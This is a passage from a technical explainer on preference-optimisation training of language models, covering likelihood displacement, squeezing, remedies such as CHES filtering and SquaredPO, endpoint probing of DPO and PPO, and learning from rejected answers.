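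| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", " Yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Some of the gains in probability went to the chosen word with a space in front or different capitalization, which a model treats as a separate token. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In these runs, displacement was catastrophic when the chosen and rejected words meant nearly the same thing.

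The responses that gain probability can also change during training. In the OLMo-1B runs where the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to " no" and " No". A developer who stopped at step 5 would therefore have had a model that often agreed with the statement, even though further training would have made it disagree, with a slightly different spelling of "No".

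Earlier work attributed displacement to small models, many training examples, long answers, or the SFT stage before DPO. These factors may make it worse, but none is necessary. The experiment used one prompt and one token, and its largest model had 8 billion parameters. Without SFT, Llama-3-8B's probability for "Sure" over "Yes" still fell from 0.99 to almost zero.

### Predicting which pairs cause the fall

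For answers of many tokens, the overlap between the two gradients depends on the hidden states at every position. Razin and colleagues derived an approximate measure from this, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer. Apart from the sign, the CHES score has the same form as the earlier condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the exact expression, each pair of token positions has its own coefficient. CHES sets every coefficient to one, although on average only about 69% of them are positive.

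The simplified score, CHES, predicted well which chosen answers would become less likely. The team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model tested, the higher the group's CHES score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, that probability rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, although earlier work had proposed it.

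CHES also depends on the lengths of the two answers. If every hidden state were the same vector of length one, a pair with a chosen answer of m tokens and a rejected answer of n tokens would score m × n − m², which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Real hidden states aren't identical, but most point in broadly similar directions, and the high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data using a version of CHES that divides by the lengths.

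One experiment tested filtering on a safety task. Each model generated two answers to each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same kind, a reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often. Instead, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell similarly.

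Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as with "No" and "Never". Probability moved from refusals in general towards compliance. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, fewer than 20 pairs, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Filtering stopped working when it kept much more than 15% of the pairs. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less, even with its weight tuned for the highest refusal rate.

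The size of the collapse partly reflects the training settings. The team used the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, and a lower rate might have produced a smaller drop. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal also tended to have low CHES scores, so discarding the ties would probably have achieved much of the benefit. CHES is more useful for open-ended answers, where no label shows that two answers are nearly the same. Discarding such pairs loses any information they contain, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes using them to find small perturbations of the model that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

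### Samples from the reference policy fall on average

Another cause has nothing to do with similar answers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues linked displacement to the SFT stage in *From r to Q\** (2024), and a short calculation shows the connection. Draw answers from the reference policy and average their log ratios:

average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], with y sampled from π_ref = −KL( π_ref ‖ π )

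For answers sampled from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability during training is the negative of a KL divergence, which is never negative. The average therefore starts at zero, and any change to the model's distribution makes it negative. Making some answers more likely must make others less likely, and on a log scale the losses count for more than the gains.

SFT on the chosen answers brings the reference policy close to the distribution they came from. If the two matched exactly, the chosen answers would be equivalent to samples from the reference policy, and their average log ratio could only fall. The closer the match, the less that average can rise.

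When both answers in each pair come from the reference policy and a rater picks between them, the same identity gives

average log ratio of chosen answers = ½ × average margin − KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The chosen answers can become more likely on average only while half the margin exceeds the divergence. This is easy early in training because, for small changes to the model, the margin grows in proportion to the change while the divergence grows with its square. Later, the divergence tends to catch up with half the margin.

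The argument concerns averages over fresh answers, so a model can still make the answers in a finite training set more likely by memorising them. The limit also doesn't apply to pairs from other models, such as the Olmo 3 pairs. The identity doesn't show which answers became more likely, so we can't use it to distinguish a harmless fall from a catastrophic one.

### Where the lost probability goes

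In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the probability of many kinds of answer during DPO, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. They trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. Everything they tracked became less likely, so they looked for which other outputs had become more likely.

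Their explanation is the squeezing effect. Lowering the log probability of one token by gradient descent raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these gets the largest increase, and if that increase is large enough, the others become less likely. The table shows one such step for four tokens with independent scores.

| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
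|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.749 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.126 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and moves all the lost probability to A, whereas pushing down A spreads its probability over all the others. Off-policy pairs usually resemble the first case, because the model would hardly ever write their rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason why training on the model's own answers tends to work better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also attributes squeezing to rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from the preferred ones, because DPO doesn't reduce their gradient enough.

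To look for the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland went through each chosen answer and recorded the model's most likely token at every position. The summed log probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 during DPO, a larger gain than the chosen answers made during SFT, when they rose from −130 to −90. The top tokens don't form a text that the model would write, because it predicts each one from the chosen answer's earlier tokens instead of from the earlier top tokens. The model thus became much more certain of its first choice at each position, whether or not that choice was good, and a model in this state may repeat phrases.

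Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone can't make the chosen answer less likely. Suppose B is the chosen token and D the rejected one, at the same position and with a fixed hidden state. Pushing B up also lowers every token's score in proportion to its current probability, while pushing D down raises every score by the same amount. These effects cancel, leaving only the direct increase in B's score and decrease in D's, so B becomes more likely.

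The objection is correct for that case, but the cancellation is exact only while the two answers share the same preceding text. After their first different token, DPO raises the probability of tokens that follow the chosen text and lowers the probability of tokens that follow the rejected text. Because both answers depend on the same parameters, some of the downward push, and the squeezing that comes with it, also affects the chosen answer. The two accounts are therefore reasonably compatible. Overlap between the gradients explains why the chosen answer becomes less likely, and squeezing explains why the probability it loses often moves to the outputs that were already most likely. The toy case, where "Yes" started at 0.05, shows that this doesn't always happen.

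### Remedies

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a condition that makes it possible to compare many of the remedies. Any loss built from the two log probabilities pushes the chosen answer up with some weight w_c and the rejected answer down with some weight w_r. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and let L be the length of the rejected answer's gradient divided by that of the chosen one's. When ρ is positive, as it usually is, a small step lowers the rejected answer without lowering the chosen one if

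ρ × L ≤ w_c / w_r ≤ L / ρ

Both answers become less likely if the ratio of the weights is below this range, and more likely if it is above. DPO always gives the two answers equal weights, so its ratio is 1. If ρ is 0.8 and L is 1.5, the range runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO makes both answers less likely. If the gradients have equal lengths, the range always includes 1.

An SFT term raises w_c. With β at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the ratio at the start of training is 1.05 to 0.05, or 21, far above the range in this example. This keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely, but the rejected one may become more likely along with it. Chen and colleagues found that CPO, a loss that includes an SFT term, often made both answers more likely. A smaller SFT weight lowers the ratio at first, but the ratio climbs again as the margin grows and the DPO part weakens.

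Other methods lower w_r. DPO-Shift reduces the rejected term by a schedule that is the same for all pairs. The gate that Mouiche and Bahi propose reduces it only for rejected answers that are already unlikely, by multiplying their log ratio by

gate = σ( 50 × (s − 0.10) )

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.99, and training proceeds almost as in DPO. The gate falls to 0.5 at s = 0.1 and to 0.02 at s = 0.02. The gate also makes the margin inside the loss smaller, which keeps the factor c from shrinking, so the loss keeps pushing up the chosen answer's probability for longer.

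Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M. The table shows average changes in log probability relative to the SFT model.

| Method | How it differs from DPO | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | SFT on rejected answers too | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | Weaker rejected term for all pairs | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
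| IPO | Aims for a fixed, finite margin | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | Ties each log ratio to a fixed target | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | Weaker rejected term for unlikely answers | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ren and Sutherland proposed extended SFT to make rejected answers more likely before DPO starts pushing them down. In their own test, it slowed the squeezing. After four epochs of DPO (four passes through the data), ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. In the table, extended SFT does not improve the probability of the chosen answers, so a model can evidently give better answers without assigning more probability to the chosen ones.

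DPO-Shift's poor result may depend on its schedule. A second version of the gate, which uses a rejected answer's least likely tokens, never cuts the rejected term below 44% of its normal strength, yet the chosen answers still rose by 1.3. At least for this small model, a moderate reduction was enough when applied in the right place.

IPO, Cal-DPO and the gated loss all reach smaller margins than DPO, and part of their advantage may be that they change the model less. Comparing the methods at equal margins, or at equal distances from the SFT model, would test this.

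Chen and colleagues adjust both weights. Their method, reward calibration, estimates the lengths of the two gradients during training and rescales the updates so that w_c / w_r equals L, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. This gives the two updates equal lengths. On Mistral-7B it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncalibrated run had failed, however, scoring slightly worse than guessing (22.7%) on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked, calibration raised the average by only 0.5 points, from 44.8 to 45.3. The DIL loss of Xiao and colleagues, which treats the chosen and rejected answers in separate terms, often stayed within the range without calibration, and calibration added almost nothing to two versions of it on Mistral-7B. But DDRO, which also uses separate terms, averaged 16.5 on the same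 model without calibration and 36.3 with it. *ACPO* (2026) also treats the two answers differently, using asymmetric constraints to counteract displacement in models that take images and text.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. Penalties of this kind average f(t) over samples from the reference policy, where t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e (about 0.37) rather than at t = 1, where the answer's probability is unchanged.

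This does no harm when the penalty covers every possible answer, because the probabilities have to add up to one. But the DPO loss contains only the answers in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss can be derived either from the problem with the full penalty or from one whose penalty covers only those answers. In the second problem, the best policy cuts each answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its original probability, provided some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That is nearly always true when the dataset has only two answers per prompt.

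They therefore require f to have its lowest point at t = 1 or above, and choose f(t) = ½ (log t)². The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with a separate β for each answer, equal to the original β divided by t, so if an answer falls to half its original probability, its β doubles. The loss also levels off much sooner. With β at 0.1 and the chosen answer's probability unchanged, DPO reaches 88% confidence in the chosen answer only when the rejected one has become about 500 million (e²⁰) times less likely. SquaredPO reaches that level when the rejected answer has fallen to about 11% of its original probability.

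The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model.

| Epochs | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though much less than under DPO. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% did. SquaredPO clearly prevented damage from long training, but with a win rate of 51%, it hardly improved on the original model. The condition on f is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not shown that it is sufficient.

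Another approach changes the optimiser instead of the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss.

The models, datasets and measures differ across these results, so they don't show which remedy is best. Removing pairs whose two answers are nearly identical is the most direct fix for the most damaging failure, the loss of refusals. For other data, the evidence favours limiting how much training lowers the probability of rejected answers that are already unlikely. Stopping early takes even less computation, and DPO did as well as SquaredPO after one epoch.

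### When a fall is harmless

When many answers would do equally well, users will not notice if probability moves from the chosen answer to its paraphrases. A fall in the chosen answer's probability may even be desirable when that answer is worse than what the model already writes, as in the experiments of Geng and colleagues. But few answers to a maths problem are correct, and Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic there. They suggest that this is why DPO has often lowered scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks.

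The average log ratio of the chosen answers can fall even when training has worked perfectly. In the earlier example where raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B makes up 35% of the chosen answers. At the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1, the model almost always gives A. The log ratio of A is 0.69, since its probability has roughly doubled from one half, while that of B is −13.2. The average over the chosen answers is therefore 0.65 × 0.69 − 0.35 × 13.2, or about −4.2.

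If the average falls, it is therefore worth sampling new answers from the trained model and judging them to see whether the probability moved to another spelling of "no" or to "Yes".

### Does RLHF with a reward model show it?

There is little direct evidence about RLHF, since most of the experiments concern DPO and its relatives. Part of the answer follows from the mathematics. The identity for samples from the reference policy holds for any training method, and the example of A and B concerns the RLHF optimum. If the preference pairs came from the SFT model, their chosen answers can lose probability on average under RLHF too.

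The harmful kind of displacement should be less common in reinforcement learning, which lowers the probability of answers the current model has just produced. Most of these answers have high probability, so squeezing is weaker. But because parameters are shared, making a poor answer less likely can still make a similar good answer less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The paper defines an influence score for each token, meant to identify harmful tokens before the update.

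Reinforcement learning can also correct mistakes made during training in a way that DPO on a fixed dataset can't. In the toy case, "Yes" ends up with a probability of 0.53. A model in reinforcement learning would produce "Yes" in about half of its samples, and if the reward model gave those samples low scores, training would make "Yes" less likely again. The DPO loss for "No" and "Never" has no term for "Yes", however likely "Yes" becomes.

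## How much of the change comes from imitating preferred answers, and how much from avoiding rejected ones?

The margin that DPO trains is the sum of two numbers:

margin = imitation score + avoidance score

The imitation score is the log ratio of the chosen answer. The avoidance score is the negative log ratio of the rejected answer, so it is positive when the rejected answer has become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.20, and two training runs both reach a margin of 3.

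| | Reference policy | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation score | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| Avoidance score | 0 | +1 | +6 |
| Probability of chosen answer | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Probability of rejected answer | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.9945 |

With β at 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.55 for both runs. The model from run 1 usually gives the chosen answer, while the model from run 2 gives an answer outside the pair more than 99% of the time. Whether run 2 went well depends on what those other answers are, which neither score measures.

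For answers of ordinary length, even the total in the last row doesn't help. A particular 500-token answer is so improbable that the answers outside the pair have a total probability of almost exactly 1 both before and after training. To see what changed, one has to sample from the model before and after training and compare the kinds of answers it gives.

By these scores, all of the change from ordinary DPO in Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M experiment came from avoiding rejected answers, because the chosen answers also became less likely. With their gated loss, both scores were positive.

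### Why the scores don't identify the cause

Each DPO update has a positive half, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up, and a negative half, which pushes the probability of the rejected answer down. Both probabilities depend on the same model parameters, so each half changes both the imitation score and the avoidance score, and neither score measures the effect of one half alone.

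Take a small step in which the chosen answer's gradient has a squared length of 4, the rejected answer's has a squared length of 9, and their overlap (the inner product) is 5. Up to a common factor, the effects are:

| | Imitation score | Avoidance score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive half | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Negative half | −5 | +9 | +4 |
| Both | −1 | +4 | +3 |

The positive half raises the imitation score by 4, but the score still falls overall. The positive half also reduces the margin, because it makes the rejected answer more likely by a larger factor than the chosen one. If the two gradients pointed in opposite directions instead, making the rejected answer less likely would make the chosen answer more likely, and part of the imitation score would come from the negative half.

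### Endpoint probing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, and Why?*, assign credit by looking back from the end of training. They have the finished model answer a set of prompts, always taking the most probable token, and use these answers as the target. They then return to checkpoints saved during training and test whether each half of the update would have made the target answers more likely. At each checkpoint they calculate

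endpoint score = e · g

Here e is the gradient of the endpoint loss, which is the average negative log probability of the target answers, and g is the gradient of the training loss. A small training step with learning rate η lowers the endpoint loss by about η times the score, so a positive score means the step moves the model towards its eventual answers. Gradients add, so the score for the whole update is the sum of the scores for its halves.

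In the earlier example, DPO trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", but "Yes" became the most likely answer. At the start, the gradients of the three log probabilities along the relevant direction are −0.05 for "No", −1.05 for "Never" and +2.95 for "Yes". With "Yes" as the target, the positive half scores 2.95 × (−0.05), or −0.15, and the negative half scores 2.95 × 1.05, or +3.10, leaving out the factor c that multiplies both. According to the probe, the move to "Yes" comes entirely from the negative half. Because "Yes" is a bad answer here, a positive score doesn't mean that a half improved the model.

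### What the probe found in DPO

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues took a Pythia-2.8B model after SFT and ran DPO on it with the UltraFeedback pairs. The target answers were responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which were related to the training prompts but unfamiliar to the model. The team probed the model every 1,000 steps and averaged the results over three runs.

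The update as a whole moved the model towards its final answers throughout training, but its two halves switched roles. At first, the positive half moved the model towards those answers and the negative half moved it away. The negative half began to dominate at around step 3,500, and after about step 5,500 the positive half was moving the model away from those answers. When the team generated the target answers from prompts in the training data, the halves did not switch roles, and the positive half kept moving the model towards its final answers.

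The gradients from the positive and negative halves stayed within the same order of magnitude, which is evidence against the reversal being caused by the positive half's gradient shrinking away as the chosen answers became easier to predict. Wang and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation. Late in training, the positive half increasingly makes the model memorise particular chosen answers, which helps on those prompts but not on new ones. The negative half moves probability from the rejected answers to others that the model already finds likely. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar prompts fits this account, though it doesn't show directly that memorisation caused the reversal.

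The balance between the two halves also depends on the starting checkpoint. When the team skipped SFT, most of the influence came from the positive half and little from the negative half. Presumably the positive half was teaching the model things SFT would have taught it, such as the general form of a good answer.

### Training only on rejected answers

Negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the chosen answer from the loss altogether. Researchers developed it for unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular material. Its loss is

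NPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ( −β × log ratio of rejected answer )

Differentiating this loss shows that training pushes down each rejected answer with weight 2σ(β × log ratio). The weight starts at 1 and, with β at 0.1, falls to 0.54 when the log ratio reaches −10 and to 0.01 at −50. The log ratio compares the model with the reference policy, so an answer that is already far less likely than under the reference policy gets only a small further push. Minimising the rejected answer's log probability directly would keep the weight at 1.

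A later version of the paper, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, applies the probe to NPO and finds that negative learning alone can shape a stable target, with updates that keep pushing the model towards the answers it gives once trained. That negative learning shapes the target is expected, since NPO's loss has only the negative half. The stability is more informative, because the updates could have pushed the model one way early in training and another way later.

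### PPO and GRPO

In PPO, a sampled token belongs to the positive or negative half according to the sign of its advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse the token turned out than expected. Wang and colleagues found that the positive half pointed towards the final answers throughout, while the negative half offset it, so the total stayed close to zero and slightly negative. GRPO gave a similar pattern in experiments on reasoning and tool use, with somewhat more fluctuation.

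They interpret this as exploration, in which the negative half keeps the model from settling too early on answers that have earned high rewards so far. The measurement shows only that the two halves opposed each other with respect to one set of final answers.

The slightly negative total for PPO is also odd. If the probe were accurate at every training step, the scores over a run, each multiplied by the learning rate, would add up to the total gain in the log probability of the final answers. The finished model produced those answers by choosing its most likely token at each position, so one would expect the gain to be positive. The probe probably missed some of the change in log probability.

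### How far the probe can be trusted

The endpoint score is a first-order approximation, which treats the endpoint loss as a straight line over the length of one step. Wang and colleagues bound the error:

| actual fall in endpoint loss − η × score | ≤ ½ × H × η² × ‖g‖²

H measures how quickly the gradient of the endpoint loss changes as the parameters move. The sign of a score is reliable if the score's absolute value exceeds ½ × H × η × ‖g‖². Large positive scores like those for DPO are safer to interpret than the near-zero totals for PPO, where a small error could reverse the sign.

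The step that the probe is based on can also differ from the real training step, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each gradient and mix it with earlier ones. The team probed PPO only every 400 steps and DPO only every 1,000. They prove that a score keeps its sign between checkpoints if the parameters move little enough, but they don't show that their own runs met this condition.

The probe also depends on the path training took. At step 6,000, both halves have already shaped the model, so the score doesn't show what either would have done on its own. Finding that out requires removing one half and training again.

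### Removing one half at a time

Wang and colleagues removed the negative half of DPO for the first 3,000 steps in one run. In another, they continued from the 6,000-step checkpoint without the positive half. Both changes lowered the win rate, even though the half removed was opposing the model's final answers at that time. Avoiding rejected answers early in training and imitating preferred ones late were therefore both useful, perhaps because they limited overfitting or kept the other half from going too far.

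The team then tried changing the balance gradually. Their variant of DPO multiplies the chosen answer's log ratio by 1 − λ and the rejected answer's by λ, and raises λ from 0 to 1 during training. It therefore begins with imitation and ends with avoidance. These are average win rates over five runs, with the best settings found for each method:

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|
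| Pythia-2.8B | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7% | 69.5% |

Performance usually dropped once avoidance had almost completely replaced imitation.

These results are hard to reconcile, because in the main Pythia comparison the gradual schedules also left out the rejected answers for the first 2,500 or 3,000 steps, much like the removal that did harm. The difference may come from the gradual return of the rejected answers, but it may also come from the strength of training, since the two weights add up to 1 in the gradual method and 2 in ordinary DPO. A run with λ fixed at one half would help to separate the effects of timing and strength.

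For PPO, slightly weakening the part of the update that makes disfavored answers less likely, at regular intervals, raised the win rate on Pythia from 56.0% to 56.9%. Halving that part's weight instead risked rapid overfitting to answers that had earned high rewards early on.

### Why avoidance needs an anchor

The SFT loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the examples. A loss that only lowers the probability of rejected answers has no comparable target. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a rejected answer A, 0.3 to B, 0.2 to C, and almost nothing to a string of gibberish. A model that always answers B and a model that always produces the gibberish both avoid A completely, so they get the same loss. The loss also keeps falling as the probability of A drops from one in a million to one in a billion and beyond, so training has no natural stopping point.

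Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive what is missing. They start from imitation. Let s be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and average over samples from the reference policy. Imitating the accepted answers means maximising the left side of this equation:

E[ s × log π(y) ] = E[ log π(y) ] − E[ (1 − s) × log π(y) ]

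The last term lowers the probability of the rejected answers. The term before it equals −KL( π_ref ‖ π ) plus a constant, so it keeps the model close to the reference policy. Imitating the accepted answers is therefore the same as avoiding the rejected ones while imitating everything the reference policy does. The reference policy's answers include the good ones, which are missing from the rejected set.

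If f is the share of the reference policy's answers that raters reject, dividing by f gives an objective that needs only rejected answers and the reference policy:

−( average log π of rejected answers ) − (1/f) × KL( π_ref ‖ π )

In the example, f is 0.5, so the anchor should have a weight of 2. The best distribution then gives A nothing, B 0.6 and C 0.4, exactly what imitating the accepted answers would give. A weight of 4 is too cautious and leaves A at 0.33. With any weight below 2, the objective has no maximum, because lowering A further always improves it. (The divergence here runs in the covering direction, opposite to the usual RLHF penalty.)

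Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model's scores split them into two accepted and two rejected. Training on accepted answers alone was stable at every anchor weight they tried, including zero. Training on rejected answers alone also raised the reward, but was stable only with an anchor weight above 1. Below 1, the total push away from rejected answers is stronger than the anchor, and the squeezing effect can reinforce itself.

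Training on both preferred and rejected answers raised the reward fastest. The resulting model was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model, and its win rate against the original Gemma model, as judged by GPT-4, then fell.

The team's clearest figures are average rewards for a robot that learned to stack objects. In all four runs below, the robot learned by imitating 140,000 attempts, many of them bad. Some runs also used accepted or rejected actions from the first 40,000 attempts.

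| | No accepted actions | With accepted actions |
|---|---|---|
| No rejected actions | 24 | 26 |
| With rejected actions | 77 | 93 |

The rejected actions accounted for most of the improvement. Adding them produced a gain of 53 points without the accepted actions and 67 points with them. Adding accepted actions produced a gain of 2 points without the rejected ones and 16 points with them. Averaged over the two comparisons, avoiding rejected actions accounts for about 87% of the total gain. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for language models, or even for other robots, because the team deliberately built a dataset with few good examples among the labelled attempts so that the effect would be strong.

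### Learning only from right or wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, made a similar comparison for mathematics, using correctness checked by a program instead of preference as the signal. The model answered each of 7,500 training problems several times. In one run it learned only from its correct answers, and in another only from its incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved, with one try per problem in the first three columns and 256 in the last, where one correct answer was enough.

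| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 | 96.9 |
| PPO, using both | 76.6 | 8.5 | 62.0 | 96.3 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 10.6 | 62.0 | 96.7 |

A model trained only to avoid incorrect answers did about as well on the first try as one trained only to produce correct ones. Differences of a point or two on AIME and AMC23 mean little, because both are small sets of competition problems. On MATH, training on correct answers alone added 10.9 points, training on incorrect answers alone added 12.5, and the best runs using both added 13.4. The two contributions largely overlap, whereas in the robot experiment each made the other more useful.

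With a pass/fail reward, there is a mathematical reason to expect this overlap. The probabilities of answering correctly and incorrectly add up to one, so

∇P(correct) = −∇P(incorrect)

Pushing correct answers up and pushing incorrect ones down produce the same update when averaged over unlimited fresh samples from the current model. In this setting, the change can't be divided between the two, even in principle. DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, so the updates from raising preferred answers and lowering rejected ones can differ.

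The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must therefore come from how practical training departs from that average. The model generated only eight answers per problem, and the training limited the size of each update and made several updates per batch. With few samples, the two halves produce different errors. Raising the probability of one correct answer takes probability from all other answers, including correct ones, while lowering the probability of an incorrect answer spreads it over the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

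The same identity makes the opposition between the halves in GRPO harder to interpret. For a pass/fail reward, the two halves should usually agree if the batch is large enough, so some of the opposition the probe detected may come from sampling too few responses.

Redistributing probability in this way can only work if the model already gives good answers some probability. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in its non-reasoning mode, where it answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. Learning from incorrect answers alone raised its first-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached in reasoning mode before this training. Learning from correct answers alone did not improve the score. The model already had the ability, and learning from incorrect answers was better at bringing it out. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which are unusually strong at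 mathematics, and learning from incorrect answers might help much less in a model that rarely gets a problem right.

Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs and found that training worked better without one. This is weaker evidence against an anchor than it seems, because their training had two partial substitutes for one. The incorrect answers were the model's own, so training pushed down only answers that the model was actually giving. And once the model stopped making a mistake, the push stopped. In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, half of the answers to every prompt counted as rejected however good they were, so the push never stopped. Even with these substitutes, training on incorrect answers alone made the model worse after hundreds of updates. Also training on correct answers, at a tenth of the normal weight, prevented the decline.

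The results don't transfer directly to preference training. An incorrect solution to a maths problem is incorrect regardless of the alternatives, but a rejected answer may be good and have lost to a slightly better one. Zhu and colleagues point out that many RLHF recipes subtract the average reward of a batch, so the same answer can count as positive in one batch and negative in another. Training a model to avoid such an answer may make a good response less likely.

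The choice of wrong answers also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence from Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random errors, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Near misses are difficult for DPO because they closely resemble the correct solution, and such pairs are prone to likelihood displacement.

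## How far does a trained model move from its base policy, and how is that measured?

The distance between a trained model and its base policy depends heavily on the measure, because different measures use different answers. In a small example, a prompt asks for the capital of France, and both models reply with an opening word and a city, each one token long. The choice of city doesn't depend on the opening word.

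| Token | Base policy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| That's | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probably | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Definitely | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The trained model's most likely answer is "Definitely Paris". Three common measures give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Log ratio of "Definitely Paris" | 2.83 |
| KL(trained ‖ base), using the trained model's answers | 1.74 |
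| KL(base ‖ trained), using the base policy's answers | 1.21 |
| Rank of each token under the base policy | 4th, 1st |

### The log ratio of a fixed answer

A log ratio requires only a text and the probability each model gives to its tokens. The probability of "Definitely Paris" rises from 0.04 to 0.675, making it about 17 times as likely. "Definitely" contributes 2.71 of the log ratio and "Paris" only 0.12.

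Because the token log ratios add up, long answers tend to have large totals. If every token of a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the log ratio is 5, well above that of "Definitely Paris", although no single token's probability has changed noticeably. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but can hide an important change. If training makes "Yes" 100 times as likely as the first word of a 500-token answer and changes nothing else, the average log ratio per token is only 0.009, even though the model now often agrees where it used to refuse. It is safer to report the total, the average and the positions where the change occurred.

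The choice of text can change the sign of the average log ratio. In the example, the average for the same two models is +1.74 over the trained model's own answers and −1.21 over the base policy's answers. The imitation and avoidance scores are also log ratios, but they are computed on dataset answers, which may come from neither model.

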